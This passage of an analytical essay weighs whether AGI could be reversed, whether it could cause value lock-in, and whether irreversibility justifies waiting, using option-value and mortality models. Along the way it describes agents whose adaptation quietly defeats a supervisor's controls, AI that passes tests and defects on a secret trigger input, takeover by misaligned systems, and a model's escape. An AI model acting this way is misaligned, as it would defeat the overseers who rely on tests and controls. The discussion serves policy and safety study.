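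The other example is the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 they had destroyed nearly 2,700. Each side let the other's inspectors visit its bases and watch a missile factory. Aguirre attributes the arms agreements of this period to leaders realising that a nuclear attack would be disastrous for the attacker even if nobody struck back, because of its effect on the climate. In terms of the game, this lowered the value of winning. But both countries kept other nuclear weapons that could serve much the same purpose, and the treaty ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of breaking it.

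Both cases depended on having substitutes and being able to detect cheating. Narrow systems could replace AGI in many jobs, though probably not in research. Inspectors could monitor large data centres, but not stored copies of the weights. AGI would also have far more uses than CFCs or one class of missile, so more people would have a reason to oppose a ban. The two cases show that practical obstacles can be overcome, but reversing AGI would be much harder.

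### Whether political will could return

Political will also fluctuates, so its absence today is not a point of no return. Kokotajlo's definition of that point allows for this, because it requires people to lose an ability, not just interest.

A defender of irreversibility can reply in two ways. First, if Kulveit and colleagues are right, governments could become so dependent on AI that no official or voter could act on a change of mind. Second, reversal could become harder while few people wanted it. Suppose that public anger about AI peaks every ten years. At the first peak, hospitals could still rehire retired radiologists, but by the third they would have to rebuild the profession from nothing, and the same amount of anger might not be enough. But the second reply requires reversal to keep getting harder, and people can prevent that by keeping some of the old skills and institutions alive.

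Some people may not want a reversal. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) reports that many people in San Francisco's AI industry consider handing control to a benevolent AI one of the better outcomes. One person who builds AI at a large company told her that permanent human disempowerment was not his preferred outcome, but he saw no other option after superintelligence, "which we cannot stop at this point".

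Beliefs like this can be self-fulfilling. Jedlička compares them to a bank run, in which customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and so cause the failure. If enough officials think that nobody can reverse AI, none of them will prepare to do so. But people who fear that a point of no return is near may instead organise to prevent it.

### Designing systems so that abilities can be withdrawn

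Collingridge's answer to his dilemma was to choose technologies that people could still correct later. *From Emergence to Reversibility* (Han and Boyle, November 2026) applies a similar idea to groups of AI agents. Han and Boyle want a supervisor to be able to remove one of a group's abilities, keep it disabled while the agents adapt, and later restore it safely, without stopping everything else.

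Their example is a delivery service in which different agents plan routes, check them, send out vehicles and repair communications. At first every delivery needs a new route, so the supervisor can close a region by withholding routes into it. Then the checkers start to save old routes, and the repair agents learn to restore broken links. The service gets faster and no agent breaks a rule. But when the supervisor next withholds routes, deliveries into the closed region continue, because a checker passes on a saved route over a repaired link. Nobody would have noticed from the service's ordinary performance that the control had stopped working.

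Han and Boyle's solution is to add and test a new control before the old one fails. In the example this is a gate that sends out a vehicle only if it has current permission for its region. The agents can keep their saved routes, since knowing a route no longer lets them use it. A system counts as reversible if, at every stage of its growth, the supervisor has at least one control for which

risk ≤ ε and service ≥ u

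Here risk is the worst-case probability that the forbidden thing still happens, and service is how much useful work continues. The maximum risk, ε, and the minimum service, u, are chosen beforehand. If these limits are 1% and 90%, withholding routes might pass at first, with 0.5% risk and 95% service, but would fail once saved routes raised the risk to 30%. A gate with 0.8% risk and 92% service would pass. Shutting everything down would fail because it would remove the service along with the risk.

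They also propose that developers record the assumptions behind each control and recheck them before every update. A supervisor could impose a restriction immediately on limited evidence, but lifting it would require new evidence and another person's approval. This is sensible because an unnecessary restriction usually means fewer deliveries, while lifting one by mistake could bring back the harm.

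The proposal is a research agenda without experiments, and it covers only systems whose boundaries and forbidden effects have been defined in advance. It would help most when a harm is discovered late, because a supervisor could withdraw one ability without giving up the rest. It would help less with competition. Gates and checks take time and money, so a company that added them could lose business to one that did not, unless a regulator required both to add them. People would also still depend on the agents' work. A hospital could use such a control to stop its AI from reading scans, but it would still need radiologists to read them.

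## When the change would become lock-in

AGI could be permanent without causing lock-in. Even if nobody can ever return the world to its state before AGI, people might still live in many different ways, under kinds of government that nobody has thought of yet. Lock-in would occur if one group of rulers instead fixed the rules for the next million years.

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) defines an important feature of the long-run future, such as what the people in power value, as locked in at a certain time if there was notable uncertainty about it before then and far fewer outcomes have a non-trivial chance afterwards. These are the chances that an imagined observer would assign after watching millions of civilisations like ours. If this observer gave each of four forms of government a 25% chance of prevailing in the long run, and an event raised one of them to 97%,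 that event would be a lock-in.

Writing was a permanent change that left many futures possible. Nobody could uninvent it now, but literate societies have been empires, republics and theocracies. Someone in ancient Sumer who knew that writing would last forever could have predicted little else about later societies. AGI might similarly be permanent and compatible with many futures.

A lock-in can also outlast the technology behind it. Finnveden and colleagues give the example of groups that leave Earth in different directions, after which nobody can ever bring them all into one agreement. If AGI had designed their ships and everyone later gave up AGI, the groups would still be out of reach.

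Other definitions of lock-in are less useful here. *What is Lock-In?* counts any feature of the world that stays stable for a long time, which includes the pyramids, although their survival settles almost nothing about the future. The philosopher Toby Ord requires that key aspects of a civilisation's future be almost impossible to change. But William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), thinks a central case is a society that the people in power could change but never will. The future of such a society is settled, even though it is irreversible only in practice.

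Under this definition, lock-in need not be bad. Finnveden and colleagues admit that the definition applies equally to a rash decision and to the settled view of a society that has reflected for centuries. It also has no sharp boundary, because nobody has said how much uncertainty counts as "notable".

### What a lasting institution would need

Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI would make it technologically feasible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen values for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years. By AGI they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. They do not argue that anyone is likely to build such an institution, and they suggest that almost nobody might want one whose goals the founders could not later change.

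Their argument needs four conditions:

1. The institution can store its values without loss.
2. It has AGI systems that carry out those values faithfully.
3. The systems' values do not drift as they learn.
4. The institution is dominant enough to stop any rival.

The report expands on earlier work by Riedel, one of its authors, who argued in *Value lock-in notes* (2021) that a stable, goal-oriented AGI could permanently fix its own goals, which might then largely determine the future. According to *What is Lock-In?*, Riedel defined lock-in in terms of a "singleton", Bostrom's term for a world with a single decision-making agency at the top. If an AGI singleton has stable values, those values are locked in. Much of the later report is about how anyone would make the values stable.

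### Storing values without loss

Writing gave people more influence over the distant future, but a text stores too little of what its writers thought. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think of a technology they never imagined. With AGI, an institution's founders could store a mind instead. It might be an emulation (a working computer copy of someone's brain) or an AI that had questioned the founders at length about difficult cases.

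Either would be a file, and error correction can keep a file exact. Suppose that each copy of a bit has a 1% chance of flipping in a year. If the institution keeps three copies and resets them every year to whatever the majority shows, an error gets through only when at least two copies flip in the same year. The chance of this is

3 × 0.01<sup>2</sup> × 0.99 + 0.01<sup>3</sup> ≈ 0.0003

With five copies, the chance of error is about 0.00001, and each further pair of copies divides it by about 30. The error-correcting codes used in practice achieve the same reliability with much less storage. If the institution also keeps copies on every continent, only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate destruction could remove them all.

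This calculation assumes that copies fail independently. In an online discussion, Finnveden noted that error correction doesn't help if a whole magnetic hard drive loses its magnetism. Somebody has to keep moving the data to new machines, so perfect storage depends on a lasting institution as well as helping to create one. The economist Robin Hanson raises a related difficulty in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a 2022 post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He says software is immortal yet "consistently rots". An old program can stop working because the systems around it have changed, even if every bit is intact. But an institution with plenty of money could preserve or simulate the old systems too. These objections mainly affect the cost of preservation, and Finnveden and colleagues are probably right to treat storage as one of the stronger parts of their case.

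### AGI that carries out the values faithfully

Every government so far has depended on soldiers and officials with their own desires, and many have fallen when those people changed sides. An institution staffed by AGI could avoid this risk if it managed to give its systems the right goals. Engineers could test each system in thousands of simulated crises and examine its internal computations, which they can't do with a human general.

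Finnveden and colleagues accept the objection that nobody knows how to reliably give an advanced AI the right goals, but argue that lock-in requires only an easier version of the task. Human-level systems would be enough, and they could be slow and expensive, because a dominant institution could ban better ones. Their values would only need to resemble the founders' values, since founders might prefer passing on their values imperfectly once to doing so in every generation.

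However, testing could miss a disloyal system that behaved well until it saw an input it could recognise but its testers could not produce. For example, it might wait for the two prime factors of a certain enormous number, which are very hard to find but easy to check by multiplying them. Finnveden and colleagues suggest supervising a system whenever it receives a new kind of input, or using tools that reveal its intentions directly. They think it more likely than not that an institution willing to pay enough could eventually build highly transparent AGI.

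They also argue that failure would probably still change the world, because misaligned AI systems might take over. That would be lock-in too, but of values nobody had chosen. The reply omits a third possibility, that AI systems will be reliable enough for ordinary work but nobody will trust them to control an army for a thousand years. People could live with such systems for a long time without meeting this condition.

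### Preventing drift

A system that governs has to keep learning, and learning might change what it values. An AGI's values might be spread across many habits and intuitions, as human values seem to be, rather than stored in a separate file, where engineers would only need to protect the file.

The proposed remedy is to go back to the original mind. Suppose a constitution requires democratic decisions, and a million digital people ask for a vote. The institution could start several fresh copies of the mind that its founders stored, brief each one differently and compare their answers. Answers that depended on the order of the briefing would be a warning sign. MacAskill compares the procedure to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution. For everyday work, the institution could regularly reset its systems to a tested state and have less experienced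 copies supervise the more experienced ones. Resetting is the same operation as restoring a checkpoint, but here it would help rulers keep a society from changing.

Hanson doubts that immortality produces stable values. He observes that firms, clubs and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values often change greatly, as do those of individual people. His examples are good evidence that survival alone does not keep values stable. But none of those organisations could restart its founders at will, so the examples provide little evidence about the effect of resets.

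Defining drift is a harder problem. A fresh copy that has just learned about digital people may reach a conclusion the founders would have hated, and that conclusion could be either a corruption of their values or a correct application of them. Majority votes among copies remove random changes, but not a mistake that every copy makes because they all started from the same mind.

Finnveden and colleagues answer that a sufficiently cautious institution could refuse to consider troublesome questions. It could stop philosophical research and, in the extreme, technological progress. That might well work, but it would greatly reduce the range of values that anyone could preserve. If careful reflection tends to lead everyone to similar conclusions, only institutions that refused to reflect could keep different values. A civilisation that stopped technological progress too early might also be unable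 to leave Earth before the Sun made it uninhabitable. Finnveden and colleagues are less confident here than about storage. They say they know of no credible objection to total stability but can't rule out every source of drift.

### An institution that no rival could overthrow

An institution with uncontested military and economic power could use AGI to run its farms, factories and army. Strikes and mutinies would then no longer threaten it. The only remaining threat would be deliberate attacks, which it could watch for.

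Finnveden and colleagues consider the extreme case of assigning one AGI to watch each person. On one estimate, renting enough chips to match a human brain cost about $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, watching 8 billion people around the clock would cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly six times the world's annual output. But the price of computing has historically fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold each decade. At those rates, it would fall 100-fold in about 8 to 26 years, reducing the bill to $7 trillion a year. Finnveden and colleagues expect that much less surveillance would be enough, as long as it stopped people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power, or leaving for uncontrolled parts of space. MacAskill adds that rulers might not need to watch their subjects at all if they could design a population that endorsed them.

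This part of the argument is weak because it assumes the institution is already dominant. No government has ever controlled the whole world, and rival states have strong reasons not to disarm. Hanson thinks the only scenario that comes close to producing such a power is a single AI rapidly becoming more capable than all of humanity, which he considers unlikely.

Finnveden and colleagues suggest another route, in which AGI could help rivals trust each other. Two states could jointly design a system to enforce a compromise between them and give it the weapons to do so. Each would have to verify that the other's military AI obeyed the treaty, which would require a much better understanding of neural networks than anyone has now. Finnveden and colleagues' main uncertainty is cybersecurity, since a hack could do more damage in a centralised world. The institution might also eventually meet a stronger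 alien civilisation, though probably not for billions of years.

### The arithmetic of persistence

To last a million years, a regime must have an extraordinarily small chance of falling in any one year. If the yearly chance h is constant, the probability that the regime survives for t years is

e<sup>−ht</sup>

and its half-life, the time by which it has an even chance of having fallen, is about 0.693 ÷ h.

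| Yearly chance of falling | Half-life | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Chance of lasting a million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 years | 0.005% | Practically zero |
| 0.1% | 693 years | 37% | Practically zero |
| 1 in a million | 693,000 years | 99.9% | 37% |
| 7 in 10 million | 990,000 years | 99.93% | 50% |
| 1 in 10 million | 6.9 million years | 99.99% | 90% |

A government with a 0.1% risk of collapse each year would be very stable by historical standards. The Aztec empire lasted about a century, and Nazi Germany, which Hitler claimed would last a thousand years, lasted 12. A regime with a half-life of a century would have to cut its yearly risk of collapse by a factor of 10,000 to have an even chance of lasting a million years.

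Natural disasters alone could be frequent enough to prevent lock-in. Finnveden and colleagues cite Ord's estimate of 1 in 10,000 per century for the risk that a natural disaster will destroy humanity or permanently end civilisation. That is about 1 in a million per year, so a regime exposed to the same risk would have only a 37% chance of lasting a million years, even if nothing else could harm it. Their case therefore requires machines to be much harder to destroy than people. They reasonably argue that the worst asteroids and eruptions are deadly mainly because dust blocks the sunlight that plants need, and that an AI civilisation could run on nuclear power until the sky cleared. Biological pandemics would not affect it either.

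A gap in any one of the four conditions matters a lot because risks from different sources add up. If disasters, drift and rebellion each had a yearly chance of 1 in a million, the total would be 3 in a million, and the chance of lasting a million years would be about 5%. Eliminating rebellion would raise that chance only to about 14%.

The chance of falling need not stay constant, however. MacAskill describes "lock-in escape velocity", in which rulers use each period of security to arrange a longer one. They might first secure 10 years in power, use those to secure the next 20, and use those to secure the next 40. Suppose that their chance of falling is 10% in the first period, 5% in the second, 2.5% in the third, and keeps halving. Their chance of surviving every period, however many there are, is then

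0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × … ≈ 0.81

But if the chance of falling stays at 10% in each period, the regime has only a 17% chance of surviving 17 periods, or about 1.3 million years. It will almost certainly fall eventually, even though its yearly risk roughly halves with each period. To avoid this, rulers have to reduce the yearly risk faster than they lengthen the periods.

Many rulers have tried to entrench themselves, but their successors or enemies have always eventually undone their work. MacAskill replies that these rulers died, could not choose the next generation's values and faced outsiders they did not control, and that new technology could change all of this. That is a good reason not to extrapolate from past rulers such as the Aztecs, but nobody has observed a risk as low as the table requires, so any figure for an AGI-run state is a guess.

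### Karnofsky and Hanson on competition

In 2021 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argued in a series of essays that this could be the most important century in history. One of his reasons was that advanced AI might lead to societies that stayed the same for billions of years. Hanson criticised this reasoning on Overcoming Bias, arguing that competition between societies could keep the world changing.

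Karnofsky (2021), in *Weak point in "most important century"*, replied by listing what has prevented past rulers from freezing their societies: ageing and death, the replacement of one generation by the next, the limits of what governments can monitor, natural events, and many governments' wish to improve people's lives. He thought that technology could greatly weaken all of these, especially in a society of "digital people", simulated people who live in computers. Whoever controlled the computers could reset the whole environment if anything important changed. He relied on Riedel's notes for the claim that error correction could make this extremely stable.

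Karnofsky conceded that technology was less likely to end competition, since digital societies could still attack one another. But he gave three ways competition might end. The first developer of AI that automates research might turn a lead of a few months into the equivalent of a lead of several centuries. The major powers might agree to divide up the galaxy, or settlements in space might prove much easier to defend than to attack.

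He also argued that lock-in becomes more likely over time, because an open society has repeated chances to close and may never reopen once it does. If an open society has a 1 in 10,000 chance of closing each year, it has a 63% chance of closing within 10,000 years. But this argument assumes that closed societies are extremely stable, which has to be shown separately. If they had even a 0.1% chance of reopening each year, a society would be closed only about 9% of the time in the long run.

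Hanson returned to the subject in his 2022 review of MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, where he argued that MacAskill had confused two processes: a single power taking over the world and imposing its values, and competition gradually selecting the values that spread best. Hanson doubted that a takeover was likely, and added that even a power that ruled Earth would face alien competitors in roughly a billion years. MacAskill proposed limiting competition so that humanity could reflect on its values before settling anything. This worried Hanson more, because a central authority strong enough to limit competition could itself fix everyone's values.

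Hanson's objection is strong against the idea that a government could preserve the values of its choice, but weaker against lock-in as Finnveden and colleagues define it. If competition reliably favoured beings that did little except work and fight for resources, the observer of many civilisations could predict the outcome well in advance. Karnofsky makes much the same point and lists predictable competition as a possible long-run future alongside deliberate lock-in and real openness. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* describes competition pushing the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen, as it did with the rise of agriculture. Assadi finds it hard to see how to prevent this without a world government, strong coordination between states, or a strong advantage for defenders. A world government or a strong advantage for defenders could also help rulers lock in their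 own values.

### Persistent path-dependence

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill compared society to molten glass, which is easy to shape until it cools. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) objects that the comparison depends on three contentious claims: that society is now fairly plastic, that people can shape its future values, and that history tends to move from plasticity to rigidity. The objection is somewhat persuasive, because most of history looks like continual change.

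In a 2025 essay, MacAskill compares society to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably for a while and then settles in one slot. The comparison shows only that past change is compatible with future stability. To show that society will settle, he needs to identify what would slow social change, as friction slows the ball.

Several of his mechanisms have already been discussed, namely AGI-run institutions, immortal rulers, designed populations and a single dominant power. He adds that people might alter their own minds so that no evidence could change their religious or political beliefs. Major technological discoveries could also run out, which would end the upheavals that new inventions cause. If star systems are easy to defend, whoever claims them first might keep them indefinitely. An ordinary rule such as "finders keepers" could then determine who held most of the universe's resources,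 without anyone planning a lock-in.

He now prefers the term "persistent path-dependence" to "lock-in". He means effects that could easily not have happened, that last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and that predictably change how good the future is likely to be. This is a matter of degree. For example, it might make a lasting difference whether America or China became dominant after superintelligence, even if the winner's government later changed completely. *Beyond Existential Risk* similarly argues that events short of an existential catastrophe could have effects on astronomical timescales.

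MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI disempowering humanity. Variance measures how widely the possible values are spread. If the future were equally likely to be worth 0 or 100, its variance would be 2,500. Reducing that by a third, to about 1,667, would be like learning that one outcome had a 79% chance and the other 21%. That change is important, but it leaves a lot unsettled and is much smaller than the word "lock-in" suggests. The estimate is a personal judgement, with no model behind it.

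### Whether the arrival of AGI would settle the future

The arrival of AGI would itself cause lock-in if it left nobody with a real decision to make afterwards. The clearest case is a system that already had stable goals, resisted correction and quickly became stronger than everyone else combined. People would then have no chance to choose a constitution or sign a treaty.

Lock-in could also happen with obedient systems. Suppose one government was already close to dominating the world, was determined to keep its position, and lacked only loyal soldiers and officials. Once AGI supplied them, the government would still have to give the orders, but the observer could predict that it would. Under the definition, a later choice keeps the future open only if there is real doubt about what people will choose.

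Otherwise, lock-in needs further steps. Somebody has to put AI in charge of the army and police, bind it to a fixed set of rules, and protect those rules from amendment. States have to sign treaties that AI enforces, or allocate territory in space. Finnveden and colleagues do not claim that stable institutions would be feasible as soon as AGI existed, since developing systems with the right properties could take longer. People could stop at any of these steps or limit them, for instance by making an AI-enforced treaty expire after 20 years.

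AGI already exists by the less demanding definitions, and it has not caused lock-in. Several companies in rival countries have systems of similar ability, none of them dominates the world, and the systems still depend on people to run the power stations and chip factories.

The spread of copies, which makes AGI so hard to withdraw, also makes it harder for any one institution to become dominant. An AGI that one government held securely would be much easier to delete, but also much more useful to a government that wanted to rule for ever. Concentrating AGI in a few hands to keep it reversible could therefore make lock-in more likely. However, wide distribution increases competition, so it could instead lead to the kind of future Assadi describes.

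In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in February 2026, MacAskill argued against locking in today's best guesses about a good future, because they may contain errors that nobody can see yet. But some stability may be desirable. Finnveden and colleagues point out that a society might want an institution that resisted every source of change except those the society endorsed, such as voting or moral reflection. Such an institution would use many of the same techniques as a dictatorship. It would differ in what its stored constitution allowed people to amend, so a great deal would depend on who wrote the constitution.

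Lock-in might also have no identifiable date. AGI could speed up wars and political upheavals so much that leaders would want far more stability just to get through their own lifetimes. They would have to set up monitoring, loyal AI and enforceable treaties at the start, and extending these for another century might then take few extra resources. Each extension could seem a sensible precaution, and the people who approved it might never have to decide whether the arrangement should last for a million years.

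## Whether irreversibility is a reason to wait

Waiting to build AGI seems to keep the choice open, because people can still build it later but may be unable to undo it once they have. For people who think AGI has already arrived, this asymmetry argument applies to the next step, superintelligence.

Aguirre sees an "enormous asymmetric benefit in waiting versus rushing". He says almost everyone would still enjoy the rewards if AGI came later and was safe, whereas rushing could mean, in Altman's words, "lights out for all of us". In *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, Sharpe (2025) also wants people to hold off until they are far more confident that AGI is safe. He doubts that an immediate pause is feasible, and suggests agreeing now on the warning signs that would trigger a worldwide pause.

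Irreversibility is a reason to wait only if people might later wish they had chosen differently. Learning to read is also irreversible, but people don't postpone it for that reason because they don't expect to regret it.

### Option value

In the 1970s, economists worked out when it is better to delay an irreversible decision. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they do not mind risk. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, reached a similar conclusion. A government can wait a year for biologists to survey an ancient forest and still clear it afterwards, but it cannot bring the forest back once it is cleared. Option value is the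 benefit of keeping such a choice open until more is known. According to the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, it requires uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn.

Suppose that AGI would turn out well with probability 0.7, which is worth +100, and badly with probability 0.3, which is worth −200. Never building it is worth 0. Waiting costs 10 and reveals which case holds before anyone builds. The options are then worth:

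- building now: 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × (−200) = 10
- waiting, then building only in the good case: 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 − 10 = 60
- waiting but learning nothing, then building anyway: 10 − 10 = 0
- building now, if people could undo the bad outcome for a total loss of 20: 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × (−20) = 64

Waiting beats building now because it removes a 30% chance of losing 200, an expected loss of 60, while losing only 10. If people learn nothing by waiting, they lose the 10 for no benefit. If they can undo the bad outcome with little loss, the best way to find out whether it will happen is to build. So the case for waiting depends on both the outcome being irreversible and people learning something while they wait.

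The argument for waiting does not require strict irreversibility, because waiting is better whenever the total loss from the bad outcome would exceed about 33. The argument depends on how lasting the loss is, not on whether the technology can be reversed. If people could reverse the change but never would, the loss would still be 200.

Waiting can be worthwhile even if nobody learns which case holds. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* points out that delay can also make the action itself more beneficial. If safety research cut the chance of the bad outcome from 30% to 10%, building after the wait would be worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 200 − 10 = 60, the same as with perfect information.

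Decisions about AI are rarely all-or-nothing, since developers also choose how fast to go and how powerful to make each system. *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) examines whether the 1974 results extend to such choices. Earlier economists had found apparent exceptions. For example, a firm may have to buy machines before it knows the price of its product, but can hire workers afterwards. If workers cannot easily replace machines, the prospect of learning the price can justify buying more machines now, because the firm can then expand if the price is high. Narain and colleagues argue that the effect still holds widely, partly because earlier definitions of flexibility were too narrow. For AI, this suggests that doing as little as possible does not always keep the most options open. Building inspection systems now, for instance, could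 make a later pause possible.

### The deaths that delay would allow

Delay also causes irreversible losses. The legal scholar Sunstein (2008) observes in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time runs in one direction. The OECD describes the same difficulty with climate change, where nobody can recover money spent on unnecessary controls or easily reverse the warming.

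The most serious harm from delaying AGI is the death of people it might have saved. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, notes that about 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Aguirre's "almost everyone" would therefore be roughly true after a wait of three years but false after fifty. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient.

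His simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average, and that superintelligence would raise this to 1,400 by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If launching it kills everyone with probability x, it increases life expectancy as long as

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%. This startling figure depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. The model also compares building now with never building, whereas the asymmetry argument recommends building later.

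Bostrom's next model does allow for waiting. Safety research steadily reduces the chance of disaster, while people continue to die of other causes. His formula implies that it is best to keep waiting as long as

chance of disaster > (m<sub>0</sub> − m<sub>1</sub>) ÷ (m<sub>0</sub> + r)

Here m<sub>0</sub> is the yearly death rate now (1/40), m<sub>1</sub> is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r measures how fast the chance of disaster falls (0.22 if it falls by 20% a year). For a starting risk of 30%, as in the example above, the formula gives these results:

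| Yearly fall in the chance of disaster | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 30% |
| 10% | 4.5 years | 19% |
| 20% | 5.0 years | 10% |
| 50% | 3.1 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.5 years | 1% |

When AI safety progresses at a moderate rate, waiting several years is the best choice even in a model that counts every death during the delay. Waiting is not worthwhile if progress is very slow, and soon becomes unnecessary if it is very fast. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent". But Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any policy, and it is mostly a case against waiting many decades.

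The model includes only people alive today. Bostrom showed in 2003 that, including future generations, even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction. Much of the disagreement about timing is therefore about whose interests matter.

Aguirre admits that slower cures are "a real cost" of his proposal, but he expects more limited AI tools to help human scientists find many of them. If he is right, waiting would delay fewer cures. Bostrom accepts part of this reasoning. He says that if people became confident that death rates from ageing would soon fall by 90% without AGI, it might make sense to wait 50 years, since most people alive now could still expect to benefit.

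### Rivals who do not wait

Waiting keeps the option of a world without AGI only if nobody else builds it. Suppose a rival might build AGI during the wait, with the same odds of a good or bad outcome for everyone. If the rival does, waiting is worth 0, because the 10 that AGI is worth on average is offset by the 10 lost by waiting. If the probability of this is s, waiting is worth 60 × (1 − s), which is more than the 10 from building now unless s is above 83%. But if the rival's AGI would be worth −50 on average to the people who waited, perhaps because the rival would use it against them, waiting is worse than building now once s exceeds 42%.

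In the discussion below Sharpe's essay, Carl Shulman argues that if America paused alone, its lead over China would shrink, leaving less time for safety work when it matters most. Another participant replies that China might feel less hurried and pause too, or might slow down because it had been copying American models. Shulman sees some truth in the last point but still expects the gap to close. Matthew Barnett questions whether the racers are trapped. Extinction would kill them too, so he thinks they race because they consider the risk acceptable. His argument is plausible for extinction but less so for military power, which a winner would not have to share.

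Aguirre (2025), in *How to not build AGI*, agrees that no company or country can easily stop alone, and wants governments to restrain their companies and make agreements with one another. He proposes that AI chips should need renewed permission after a limited amount of work, so that a regulator could turn off a model by withholding it. If this worked, it would make a pause easier to enforce, but it would also make AGI easier to switch off later and so weaken irreversibility as a reason to pause. Chips without this restriction could still be used to evade a pause or to keep AGI running after a shutdown.

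### A pause that never ends

A ban could also close off an option if it became permanent. Bostrom compares a society that keeps postponing AGI to a swimmer who keeps planning to get into cold water in another minute. Even if nobody procrastinated like this, the people in charge might always be fairly young and healthy, with good reason to wait a few more decades. By the time they grew old, others like them would have taken over.

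In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the pseudonymous writer wolajacy (2026) argues that recent progress depends on a wave of investment that a pause would interrupt and that would be very hard to restart. The writer considers never developing superintelligence worse than accepting a moderate risk of extinction.

A loss of investment could delay AGI by years, but it is a weak reason to expect a permanent end. The papers, chips and engineers would still exist, and the potential rewards would still attract investors. If AGI cannot be undone because the know-how survives, a pause is unlikely to put it out of reach for good. Bostrom's worry is more convincing for a strictly enforced worldwide ban, which would leave nowhere for the work to continue. He finds it less risky for a leading company to use up its lead on safety work, since that pause ends when a competitor catches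 up, but he notes that such leads are now only a few months long.

### Facts that only building might reveal

The case for waiting is weakest if people would learn nothing by waiting. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), he does not expect the most fundamental disagreements about AI safety to be resolved until it is too late to change course. That seems to rule out the learning that would give waiting its option value, yet he concludes that people should pause AI development now.

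His position is consistent because a 50% risk justifies holding back without any appeal to option value. In the example, building now would be worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 200 = −50, so not building is better even if nobody learns anything more. The same is true for any risk above 33%. Below 5%, building at once is better even if waiting would reveal everything, because the expected loss that waiting prevents is smaller than the 10 lost by waiting. The prospect of learning therefore changes the decision about building now only when the risk is between 5% and 33%.

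Irving also thinks research could still accomplish a good deal. The interview summary in 80,000 Hours' *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment before superintelligence arrives* reports that he thinks companies' plans for giving AI the right goals might work, but he sees no compelling evidence that they would keep working as systems go from human-level to superhuman. He wants to slow down and pursue a much wider range of theoretical and experimental research.

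Bostrom thinks the most valuable research will be possible only once the real system exists. Researchers could then test it under controlled conditions and use its own abilities to speed up their work. He expects very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and slower progress after that. He therefore advises moving quickly towards AGI but being prepared to pause before deploying it widely.

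In one version of Bostrom's model, developers test the finished system repeatedly and decide after each result whether to launch or keep working. A system with an 80% chance of causing disaster fails each test 80% of the time, so repeated tests usually expose it, but they cannot reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. The best plan is then a rule for responding to results rather than a launch date fixed in advance. Bostrom stresses that this helps only if the people in charge are willing to act on a bad result.

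*Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* doubts that companies would pause once they reached human-level AI. A company close to success would certainly lose profit by stopping, while the disaster it risks by continuing is uncertain, so it has a strong incentive to persuade itself that the risk is small. Bostrom's plan also requires the first stage to be reversible, because developers can safely learn from a finished system only if they can contain it and delete it when the tests go badly. This seems hard to ensure after the escape of OpenAI's research model.

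### What each side has to show

The example shows roughly how strong each objection has to be. Each row of the table changes one assumption and keeps the others fixed.

| Changed assumption | Waiting is better than building now if |
|---|---|
| The wait costs more | It costs less than 60 |
| The wait may teach nothing | The chance of learning is above 17% |
| People could undo a bad outcome | The total loss would still be above 33 |
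| A rival may build anyway, with the same odds | The chance of this is below 83% |
| The pause may become permanent | The chance of this is below 71% |

Waiting looks robust against any one of these, but they can add up. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a rival builds anyway. If none does, there is a 20% chance that the pause becomes permanent, and if it does end, only a 50% chance that it has taught anything. Waiting is then worth

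0.7 × (0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × (0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 0)) = 15.4

This is only slightly better than the 10 from building now, and a somewhat more costly wait would reverse the result.

People who want to wait have to explain what we would learn by waiting or how the wait would make AGI safer, how they would restrain rivals, and what result would end the pause. The mere possibility of learning something does not justify waiting if each year of delay leads to millions of deaths. People who want to build AGI now have to show that a bad outcome would be unlikely, that someone could undo it in time, or that delay would do more harm than it could prevent. They can't rely on the benefits of AGI alone, because most of those benefits would still be available after a short wait.

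Better theory may not settle much of this. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues, who found that option value, the value of keeping a choice open, justified more conservation. But it mattered considerably less than ordinary questions, such as how much the forests were worth to people in other countries. With AGI, people similarly disagree about how likely disaster is and how much future generations count, and those judgements can easily outweigh option value.
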